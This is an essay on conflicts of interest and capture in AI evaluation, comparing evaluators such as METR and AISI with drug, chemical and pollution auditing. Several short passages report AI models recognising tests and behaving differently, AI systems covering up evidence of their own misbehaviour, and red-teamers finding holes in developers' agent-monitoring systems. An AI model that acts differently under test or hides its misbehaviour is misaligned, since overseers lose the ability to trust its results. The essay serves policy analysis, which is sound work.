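# Keeping AI evaluation credible when evaluators also write the rules

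## Who tests AI systems and who writes the rules for testing

AI evaluation is the testing of an AI system, its safeguards or its developer's practices to learn what the system can do and what risks it carries. A developer is a company that builds and releases AI models. An evaluator is a person or organization that runs the tests, whether inside a developer, in government or outside both. The field is small, and many evaluators also help write the standards, company policies and legal guidance for testing. Many have worked for developers, depend on them for access to models, or may later work for one. Experts on drugs, chemicals and climate have been in similar positions for decades, and researchers have studied the consequences. How much of that research applies to AI depends first on what AI evaluations involve and who does them.

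### What a test involves and what depends on it

Much of the policy debate concerns dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as by advising on how to make a pathogen. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Human uplift studies compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. In red-teaming, testers try to get harmful output past the safeguards, as an attacker would.

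Even a benchmark, the easiest of these to describe, involves several judgements. The testers first decide what a malicious person would need to know, and write questions about it. They choose how to grade the answers, and whether a human or another model does the grading. They try to draw out the model's best performance with prompts, tools and repeated attempts, a step called elicitation, and decide whether to leave the safeguards on while doing so. Finally, they compare the score with that of human experts and say what it implies about the danger.

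According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), developers often leave basic details of these steps out of their published reports. The omissions matter because a model tested with its safeguards on can look less dangerous than it will be once users find a way round them. Changes to the questions matter too. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols into open-ended questions, to make it harder and more realistic. That may well have improved the test, but outsiders need to know exactly what changed to compare the score with earlier ones.

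A developer may use test results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add first. As Dave, Truong and colleagues note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), several leading developers have tied their release decisions to capability thresholds, and the EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A test result can therefore delay a product, add to its cost or put the developer in breach of the law.

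### The bodies that do the testing

Developers' own teams do the central work of testing AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams assess first what a model can do and then whether its safeguards are adequate. Outside assessors support this process, some by checking how the developer did its assessment and others by applying their own methods.

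Several governments have set up bodies to test AI systems. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's requirements for makers of general-purpose models.

The best-known evaluators outside government are the non-profit research groups METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Transluce, and the safety lab Apollo Research. Commercial firms have also entered the field. Scale AI announced an agreement to test models for the US institute, under which each developer can choose whether to share its results with the government. In September 2026, Anthropic enlisted the consultancy Accenture to build an evaluation practice (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues,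 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). That same month, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with continuing access similar to an employee's.

### METR as tester and rule-writer

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks on their own. According to METR's *Updates*, it published pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group. They found new vulnerabilities in both companies' systems.

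METR has also helped shape the rules. In September 2023 it proposed responsible scaling policies, under which a developer commits in advance to particular safeguards once tests show that its models have reached particular capabilities. METR says that many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea. Capability tests, including METR's own, now have practical consequences partly because of the kind of policy METR proposed.

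METR's *Careers* page also lists two standards among the organisation's contributions. One is STREAM, which has two METR co-authors. The other is AEF-1, a list of minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations, on matters such as access to models, payment and recusal (standing aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest). The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published AEF-1 in December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. The organisations that wrote the conditions for independent testing will therefore also work under them.

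METR also advises the European AI Office, under a paid contract, on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. It has commented on draft rules and guidance from several US agencies. In March 2025 it suggested that the US government prepare for the possibility of requiring external oversight of safety plans for AI projects above some scale. METR's president, Chris Painter, co-authored STREAM and, in September 2026, testified to the US Senate on incidents involving AI agents.

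This overlap exists because people who have tried to test these models know where tests go wrong, and few others do. The worry is that an organisation acting in good faith may still favour the methods it already uses, the risks it was founded to study, and rules that increase demand for its work. METR says that accuracy and impartiality are its highest priority, that it discloses conflicts it cannot remove, and that it takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models.

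Critics with opposing views of AI risk find such assurances insufficient. Bak-Coleman (2026), who regards predictions that AI will destroy humanity as crank claims, objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's twelve member organisations have close ties to the industry through donors and staff. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, by a writer who wants above all to prevent human extinction, argues that evaluation has ended up helping AI companies. Doubts about evaluators' independence therefore do not depend only on how dangerous a person thinks AI is.

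METR is the clearest example of an organization that both tests AI systems and helps write the rules for testing, but many others do both. AISI tests models and belongs to an international network of government institutes that has completed best-practice guidance for outside evaluators. CAISI has drafted best practices for automated benchmark tests and, according to NIST (2026), promotes its approach abroad. Developers also take part in shaping the rules. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), and pointed NIST to its own reports as a record of the practices to include.

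A newer group, AVERI, similarly combines the two roles. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI has piloted an evaluation in which Google could not see the test prompts, and it endorsed the Illinois law that will require large developers to commission outside audits from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues, who argue that evaluators should look beyond catastrophic risk, also have a stake because they work for evaluation organisations.

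### Capture, conflict of interest, credibility and legitimacy

Scholars of older fields use the term "regulatory science" for research and testing done to support regulators' decisions, under deadlines and legal standards of proof. Regulators often have to decide by a set date, so they cannot always wait for more data when a result is ambiguous, as a university scientist can. Much AI evaluation resembles regulatory science even when a company makes the decision, because testers work to the company's release schedule.

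Capture occurs when a regulator or evaluator steadily shifts from serving the public interest towards serving the interests of those it oversees. It can happen without bribery. In information capture, companies gain control over decisions by submitting large amounts of technically complex material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a quantitative study of the evidence that public comments bring into US federal AI policy, found little support for the idea that such comments alone cause information capture.

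A conflict of interest is a financial, career, personal or ideological stake that could bias a person's judgement, whether or not it does. An expert with a conflict may judge fairly, and a regulator whose staff have no conflicts may still come to favour the industry if it hears from nobody else. An evaluator's past work for a developer is therefore evidence of a conflict, but it would take much more evidence to show that the industry has captured the evaluator.

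An evaluator has credibility when its audience has good reason to believe that its findings are accurate. It has legitimacy when the people affected, including those who dislike its findings, accept its right to judge.

Five large developers have worked with METR, an outside evaluator, on trial risk assessments, and the European AI Office pays for its technical advice, which suggests that well-informed parties value METR's work. Yet *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some outside evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic and intellectual movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. This objection is about who does the judging, so critics can raise it without finding a mistake in any test, and better measurements would not answer it.

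The reverse case comes from Michigan, where the state's Office of the Auditor General had an official mandate to audit and sought data on an algorithmic system at the unemployment agency. The agency relied on an outside software company for the data and, as Kalkar and colleagues recount, failed to supply credible, complete and timely records, which impeded the audits. Without such records, even an auditor with a mandate has no sound basis for its findings.

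### Why drugs, chemicals and climate are the comparison

In all these fields, the regulated parties hold evidence that outsiders need. Drug companies run or fund most of the trials that regulators use to judge their products, and this arrangement has sometimes failed badly. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which obscured worrying data on the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. AI developers have at least as much control. Kalkar and colleagues write that developers largely determine what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret the results.

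Outside auditors cannot yet make up for this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits on four levels of assurance and places the best current practice in AI on the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Climate fits this part of the comparison less well because public institutions collect most of the data, although energy companies did hold internal research that contradicted what they told the public.

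Unsettled methods are another common feature. Toxicologists often give animals high doses of a chemical and must then estimate what low doses do to people, which they can rarely observe directly. Regulators fill such gaps with default assumptions, which are rules set in advance for cases where the science is inconclusive. AI testing also has gaps, and fewer agreed ways to fill them. When NIST outlined a general standard for AI testing, it did not expect to prescribe specific methods because they were changing too fast.

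Findings in these fields also have legal and commercial consequences. A trial result can keep a drug off the market, a toxicity estimate can determine a legal exposure limit, and climate assessments inform emissions policy. People with a stake in a result therefore have a reason to dispute the method that produced it, which makes it hard to tell an honest scientific objection from a self-interested one. The main reason to look outside AI is to learn from studies of how older regulators dealt with this difficulty.

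### Where the comparison weakens

AI models change much faster than drugs do. An approved drug keeps the same active ingredient for as long as it is on sale, so researchers can keep studying it for years. Leading AI developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. The usual remedy for a biased or careless study is to repeat it, but the new results may come too late to affect any decision about the model.

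AI evaluation also lacks an agreed endpoint, the outcome a trial measures, such as patient survival. AISI reports that participants at a meeting of government institutes observed that evaluations, such as scores on public benchmarks, do not always measure risk. The lack of an endpoint limits what the older research can offer. A historian of drug regulation can count the approvals that ended in withdrawal and check whether the experts who voted for them had ties to the manufacturer. Nobody can count errors in this way for a catastrophe that has not happened. Research on human judgement should carry over better, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited back faces much the same temptation whether the product is a drug or a language model.

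A model, unlike a chemical, may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. The nearest precedent is Volkswagen, which McCaslin and colleagues list among their cautionary cases. The company fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut exhaust fumes during them. People planned that deception, and investigators could trace it to them. During training, however, a model may learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone at the developer intending it, so an honest developer and an honest evaluator could still reach a false result. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour.

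Finally, there are few qualified evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool that overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the contractors they hire. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws on earlier research to argue that who can do consequential work depends on access to models, legal protection and institutional standing as well as ability. Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, reproduces a statement that METR and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. The shortage can make recusal difficult. A drug regulator that learns of an expert's stake in a product can often call on someone else, but an AI body that excluded everyone with a past job, a close friend or an access agreement at a developer might struggle to find enough people who know how to run the tests.

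## Theories of capture and of regulatory science

Economists and sociologists have both studied experts who depend on the people they judge. Economists study incentives, such as who gains from a rule and when a tester would benefit from softening a report. Sociologists of science study how experts agree on what counts as a good enough test when the question cannot be settled by experiments alone. The two groups give conflicting advice on who should write the rules for testing.

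### Regulation that an industry acquires

George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. New firms can enter a subsidized industry and claim a share of the subsidy, so Stigler expected any industry or occupation with enough political power to try to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938.

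His main statistical evidence concerned trucks, which were taking business from American railways by 1930. He compared state limits on truck weight and found they were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where rail hauls were long, which meant trucks competed less with trains. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck serving two or more railway stations could carry only half the load of a truck serving one.

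Applied to AI, the theory raises the question of which developers could afford a required test. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports an argument from Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's work. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large established firms bear the cost more easily than small innovators, even if the requirement improves health on balance. Mandatory AI evaluations could put small developers at the same disadvantage. Stigler's remark about occupations also applies to evaluators, since a standard that only today's evaluators can meet would protect them from competitors, whether or not any developer wanted it.

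Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now identify it with the idea. A fifty-year reassessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Stigler also inferred the purpose of a regulation from its effects, which is a problem because almost any rule leaves somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) used a mathematical model of product approval to show that this inference fails, because large firms can do well under a regulator that no producer has captured. A test standard that suits large AI developers is therefore weak evidence that they shaped it in their favor.

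### When it pays to soften a report

Company auditors have a more specific problem, because the client they judge also decides whether to rehire them. *Does Size Matter?* (2000), a study of auditors' reports, builds on a 1981 paper by the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo. A new client costs the auditor more at first, because the auditor has to learn the business, and much of the profit comes from later years' fees. The auditor loses that profit if the client switches to another firm.

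Suppose an auditor finds a problem and can either report it or gloss over it. Let r_f be the chance that the client keeps the auditor after a favourable report, r_u the chance after an unfavourable one, and V the value of the continuing relationship. An honest, unfavourable report is then worth r_u·V on average. A shaded report is worth r_f·V minus q·L, where q is the chance of detection and L is the loss if caught. Shading pays when the second amount is larger, which simplifies to:

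(r_f − r_u)·V > q·L

The same condition applies to an AI evaluator that takes no fee, provided V includes everything else the developer can give or withhold. In the invented example below, V consists of access to unreleased models (worth $1.2 million to the evaluator), free computing ($300,000) and its staff's prospects of future jobs ($500,000).

| | Paid auditor | Unpaid AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
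| Chance of continuing after a favourable report (r_f) | 95% | 90% |
| Chance of continuing after an unfavourable report (r_u) | 70% | 80% |
| Value of the relationship (V) | $2 million | $2 million |
| **Expected gain from shading** | **$500,000** | **$200,000** |
| Chance of detection (q) | 5% | 2% |
| Loss if caught (L) | $8 million | $8 million |
| **Expected loss from shading** | **$400,000** | **$160,000** |

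In both cases, the expected gain from shading exceeds the expected loss. The example assumes that a developer is less likely than an audit client to drop a critic, because doing so might look bad. But it also assumes that the evaluator is less likely to be caught than the auditor, because developers replace their models quickly and few outsiders can repeat the test. The expected loss would exceed the gain if the chance of detection rose above 6.25% for the auditor or 2.5% for the evaluator.

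Without the future jobs, the evaluator's gain would fall to $150,000 and honesty would be more profitable. The prospect of these jobs also gives staff different interests from their organisation's. An employee who moves to a developer keeps the whole benefit of the job, but the evaluator bears much of the damage if someone later discovers the shading.

"Favourable" here means favourable to whoever controls the next round of work. If an evaluator's donors fear AI and are more likely to renew a grant after an alarming report, the same condition applies, and the evaluator is tempted to exaggerate danger. An evaluator with worried donors and a friendly developer faces pressure in both directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

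Each term in the condition suggests a remedy. Fixed appointments that continue whatever the tester finds would make r_f equal to r_u, and the size of V would no longer matter. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, favours something similar for the fees that drug companies pay towards the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010), an interview in Pharmaceutical Executive, he proposed keeping the revenue, calling it a tax, and cutting its contractual link to the agency's performance. Back-checks, which are unannounced repeat measurements by a second party, raise q. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat have tried several such changes together on auditors of factory pollution. Credit rating agencies face the same temptation as auditors because bond issuers pay them.

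A valuable client does not always get a lenient report. *Does Size Matter?* found that, among financially troubled companies, auditors were more likely to warn that larger clients might not survive than to give the same warning about smaller ones. It attributes this to auditors protecting their reputations. In the condition, a larger client raises V, but its collapse would also raise L. Large and small companies differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reputation.

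The condition also leaves out people's wish to do honest work, which would add to the right-hand side. It fits deliberate shading of results better than judgment calls. Evaluators have to decide how hard to try to draw out a model's best performance. One who stops after a reasonable number of attempts has not falsified anything, even if a few more would have revealed a dangerous capability. The chance that anyone will call this misconduct is close to zero, and the evaluator may not notice that hoping for another invitation influenced the decision to stop.

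### Capture without a bribe

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes how regulators can come to favour an industry without expecting any reward, which he calls cultural capture. He argues that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people with higher status, and people they know socially.

Some of his evidence comes from experiments. In one, researchers gave some participants a star, supposedly for their score on a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random. Other players then offered more money to participants with stars in a bargaining game. In another, trainee officers in the Swiss army were randomly assigned to platoons and trusted members of their own platoon more than other trainees. These studies show that arbitrary groups and ranks affect behaviour, but they do not measure how much a shared university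 or a friendship changes a safety assessment.

Kwak also describes a visit to a large financial institution in 2010 by staff setting up a new US consumer protection bureau. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and named their employer, a bank regulator. US regulators typically station a group of employees inside each of the largest financial institutions, and evaluators embedded at AI companies will be in a similar position.

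The conditions that Kwak thinks favour cultural capture largely fit AI evaluation. They include regulators who closely resemble industry staff and have many social ties to them, an industry with high status and a social purpose that regulators can share, and technical questions without clear answers. A regulator who cannot judge an argument on its merits may rely instead on how much they trust the person making it.

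Group identity can also work against an industry. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who often join because they want to protect the environment and expect to oppose polluters. Many AI evaluators similarly entered the field because they worry about AI. This may make them harder on developers in general, but easier on a developer whose safety team shares their worries.

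Cultural capture is very hard to prove. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) concedes that regulatory decisions always have more possible causes than are needed to explain them, and that nobody has good data on social ties such as whose children go to school together. For example, regulators who favoured light rules before the 2008 financial crisis may simply have believed the many respected economists who said that markets worked well. Kwak's proposed remedies include recruiting people with more varied backgrounds, appointing official devil's advocates, and giving a non-governmental group full access to the regulatory process. Criticism alone may do little. When the economist Raghuram Rajan warned the Federal Reserve's main policy conference in 2005 that finance was becoming less stable, senior figures attacked his argument and policy did not change.

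### What a charge of capture has to show

Because suspicion comes so easily, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard of proof. For them, a repeated shift towards an industry's interests counts as capture only if the industry brought it about by its own intent and action. A person who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

- Say what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough for others to dispute.
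- Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
- Show that the industry deliberately acted to bring this about, with enough effect to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

A critic who says that developers have captured an evaluator that helped design their safety policies would first have to describe what a good policy would contain. Evidence that the evaluator once recommended stricter tests and later dropped them would help show that it had moved away from such a policy, and records of developers pressing for the change would help show that they intended it. Past jobs, free access and friendships show only that the evaluator had a motive or that the developers had an opportunity. An evaluator whose views had drifted through daily contact with a developer would not count as captured unless the developer had set out to cause the drift.

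Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases of capture, because they think false accusations are currently more common. They doubt that even the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American agency that perhaps comes closest, fully meets the standard. Good evidence has long been lacking. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they quote the legal scholar Richard Posner, who complained in 1974 that empirical research on capture "has not been systematic".

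Capture also varies in degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rules were scrapped or replaced entirely. The distinction matters for AI because an evaluator with some bias towards developers may still find dangers that nobody else would find. Carpenter and Moss point out that industries often weaken rules instead of seeking more of them, which they call corrosive capture. Examples in AI evaluation would be vague test standards or thresholds that no model ever reaches.

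This standard of proof suits judgments about what has already happened to an agency. But an organisation deciding whether an employee should evaluate a former employer's model can reasonably require recusal on much weaker evidence, because if it waited for proof, it would act too late to prevent capture.

### Reputation as a force against capture

Carpenter's history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), gives a reason to expect less capture than Stigler did. He argues that the agency's power came mainly from its reputation for competence and vigilance. In the *Pharmaceutical Executive* interview, he says capture cannot explain most of the FDA's history, because the drug industry and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of its growing powers. An agency that approves a dangerous drug may lose the confidence of doctors, Congress and patients. This loss belongs in L and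 can be very large for a respected agency.

The FDA also gained power by defining the tests. Melnick (2011), in *Power to the People or to the Professionals?*, a review of the book, explains that Congress required "well-controlled investigations" of new drugs but gave little guidance on what these were. FDA scientists took the phrase to mean randomised, double-blind trials with placebos, run by pharmacologists they respected. They also built a network of like-minded researchers in universities and drug companies. Companies that accepted this approach, such as Merck, earned trust and relatively quick approvals.

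The FDA used its oversight of other reviewers to make them stricter. Some 5,000 review boards at universities and other institutions check plans for research on human subjects. According to Melnick, the FDA examined only the boards' approvals, so a board could get into trouble for being too lenient but not for being too strict. A body that checked only reassuring AI evaluations would similarly discourage evaluators from slanting results in the developer's favour, but they might then exaggerate dangers to stay out of trouble.

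Concern for its reputation can also make an agency defend its mistakes. Melnick writes that FDA pharmacologists who had approved a drug were reluctant to admit later that it was unsafe, and that the agency's leaders gave less standing to the epidemiologists who monitored drugs already on sale. In a model by the economist Clare Leaver, which the Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* summarises, regulators who care about their careers become too generous to firms because firms complain about harsh decisions but keep quiet about undeserved favours.

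Concern for reputation can therefore make a regulator stricter or more lenient, depending on which errors people notice. When a drug kills patients, their doctors and families may complain. If an AI evaluator misses a dangerous capability, the mistake may go unnoticed unless someone uses the capability, whereas a developer facing a false alarm has good reason to object at once. In this respect AI evaluation looks closer to Leaver's model than to Carpenter's FDA, although evaluators with worried donors may also be criticized for being too lenient.

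### Questions that tests cannot settle

The economic account mostly assumes that there is a right answer, which a tester can report or hide. But regulators have to decide many questions for which no one has a right answer. According to a comparison published by the University of Colorado, they may have between 90 days and four years to decide, in a political process that requires certainty.

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called a question trans-scientific if people could put it to science but science could not answer it. One example was the effect of very low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses suggested that 150 millirem would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent, if the effect was proportional to the dose. Checking this directly with 95% confidence would take about eight billion mice.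 Another example was the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident, which engineers could not measure by running reactors until enough of them failed.

Weinberg thought scientists should say clearly where their science ended and leave the rest to public debate. AI evaluators could follow this advice in part. They can measure how often a model answers laboratory questions correctly, but nobody can run a trial to find how often its help would lead to a biological attack. An evaluator could report the score and leave others to judge the danger. But the choice of questions already depends on a view of how an attack would happen.

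Sociologists came to doubt that Weinberg's line had a natural place. In a 1983 article, Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for how scientists distinguish science from other activities to gain authority, resources or independence. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, for example, presented science as practical and based on observation when arguing against religion, but as pure theory pursued for its own sake when arguing against engineers. Evaluators who say that they only measure risks and leave policy to others are doing boundary-work, and so is a critic such as Bak-Coleman who calls predictions of human extinction crank claims. The term does not imply that either is wrong.

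Sheila Jasanoff studied this process among scientific advisers to the EPA and the FDA in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). She found that advisers, who were officially there to check the science while agencies made policy, also helped decide how much evidence was enough and which assumptions were reasonable. These decisions were partly policy, but calling the outcome "science" gave it authority. She concluded that the system worked best when agencies and advisers could negotiate where science ended and policy began. Fixing the line in advance tended to move the argument to a different stage of the process.

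Around 2000, David Guston argued that boundary organisations could manage such negotiations. These organisations bring together people from science and politics and are accountable to both. One example was the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress under a board divided equally between the two parties. Congress stopped funding it in 1995 despite this balance. An AI evaluator that answers only to its donors and to the developer that grants it access would not be a boundary organisation, even if it employed many former officials.

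David Demortain's *Scientists and the Regulation of Risk* (2011) comes closest to describing the situation in AI evaluation. It traces how several European and international standards for food and drug safety came from small networks of scientists who moved between companies, universities and public bodies. These scientists turned methods from their own work into general rules, and often went on to apply those rules. METR and the pharmacologists around the FDA both fit this pattern. Demortain's cases suggest that technical standards commonly come from people with METR's double role.

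These studies mostly describe particular cases in detail, so they cannot show how often negotiation produces good standards. They also do little to distinguish an honest compromise from one that the better-funded side has won. Open negotiation is of limited use to people who cannot afford to attend. Kwak cites the chair of a US financial regulator, who said in 2011 that probably more than 90% of his agency's 475 recent meetings had been with large institutions or corporations.

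### Separation or open negotiation

The economic account supports separating evaluators from developers. Someone other than the developer would choose and pay the evaluator, former employees would wait before testing an old employer's models, and people who did not stand to gain would write the standards. If Jasanoff or Demortain is right, such people may be unable to write a usable standard, and their judgements would probably include policy choices anyway. On this view, it would be better to let practitioners take part, publish their interests and assumptions, and have people with other training challenge them.

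Some economists recognise that separation also has a drawback. Kwak cites work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty showing that an agency may learn more from a company's behaviour when the two have similar preferences. An evaluator that a developer regards as hostile might therefore learn less about the developer's systems. But if good relations depend on never publishing bad news, the evaluator would learn a lot without telling the public much of it.

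Both approaches need protection from politicians. Wagner (2025) argues in *How Not to Design Expert Bureaucracy* that US administrative law gives political appointees almost unrestricted control over scientists in health and environmental agencies, at every stage of their work, and lets them keep their interventions secret. Public comment and outside peer review are supposed to correct the results, but regulated companies usually dominate the comments, and political officials choose the reviewers and run the review process. Keeping industry money out would not solve this problem, and publishing only the final stages of a negotiation would hide any earlier political interference.

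Wagner's argument applies most directly to government testers such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It applies less directly to METR or Apollo Research, which have no political superiors, though their reports may go to officials who do. It also needs some adjustment for AI, since *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* found little sign that public comments alone had led to information capture in this area. Wagner would have courts defer more to agencies that voluntarily document why their scientific work is reliable. This would give agency leaders a reason not to interfere with their scientists, but only if they want their rules to survive in court.

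The economic and sociological accounts predict different outcomes when practitioners write the rules. If incentives matter most, the rules should favour whoever controls the practitioners' money and access, or protect the practitioners' own market. Results should change with the source of payment, even if the same people use the same methods. If training and experience matter most, the rules should resemble the writers' usual methods, whoever pays them. The writers' mistakes need not favour the industry and should instead reflect what their field overlooks, as when the FDA's pharmacologists paid too little attention to drugs already on sale.

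Experiments could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Researchers could randomly assign evaluators to models and vary whether the developer or an independent fund paid them and chose them for later work. They could also ask panels with different mixes of AI researchers, biologists, security specialists and auditors to draft a standard for the same risk, while keeping pay constant. If evaluators' reports differed with the payment arrangement, that would support the economic explanation, and if the standards differed between panels, that would support the sociological one. Both effects could appear. Comparing existing evaluators is less informative because those who depend most on developers often also have similar training to the developers' staff and the same friends, so either explanation could account for a lenient report.

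## Experiments on auditors, experts and disclosure

Researchers have run experiments on conflicts of interest with pollution auditors, accountants, forensic psychologists and people who give advice for money. None of the participants tested AI systems, so the experiments are better evidence that such conflicts can bias judgement than of how large the bias would be at METR or AISI.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

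Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, many of them chose and paid a private firm to do it. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. This happened even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

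Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use it.
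- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits back-checked a random 20% of readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which visits the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

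Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. The table gives the share of readings for particulates (dust and soot from boilers) that were just within the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings | 19% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings were false reports of compliance. The new system cut these by about 80%, though the table shows that auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

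Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system. For one measure of water pollution, its reported readings rose by about 27 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. These differences cannot be explained by more honest firms signing up for the new system. The extra income cannot explain them either, because a firm could have spent it on better work at all its plants. However, the researchers did not compare individual auditors with themselves, so a firm might have sent its more careful staff to the plants where it expected back-checks. The evidence is also weaker when the researchers compare each firm's errors, measured against back-checks, because fewer plants had both readings.

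About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the fall was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its electricity unless readings were far above the limit, so plants slightly over it had little reason to clean up. More accurate AI evaluations would likewise do little to change developers' behaviour unless somebody was willing to act on bad results.

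The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all four. There were too few plants to test each part separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that pay mattered, although something else could have changed that year. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at old-system plants after a recent back-check there.

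Duflo and colleagues also argue that some parts of the reform would fail on their own. Without back-checks, an auditor who was paid more could keep the money without auditing any better. Back-checks would be a weak incentive if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. In terms of the shading condition, the reform both lowered the reward for a favourable report and raised the chance of detection. An AI evaluation scheme that copied only the central pool could not count on the results seen in Gujarat.

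We also should not expect the same 80% improvement in AI evaluation, because auditors in Gujarat were often inventing numbers and there is no comparable evidence against today's AI evaluators. Random assignment would also be harder because few teams are qualified and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. For complex work like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the experiment, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015.

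### Accountants and forensic experts

An auditor who invents a reading knows it is false, but bias can also affect people who are trying to be fair, and better pay or more checks may not remove it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction" and argue that professionals often do not realise how much a conflict of interest has compromised them.

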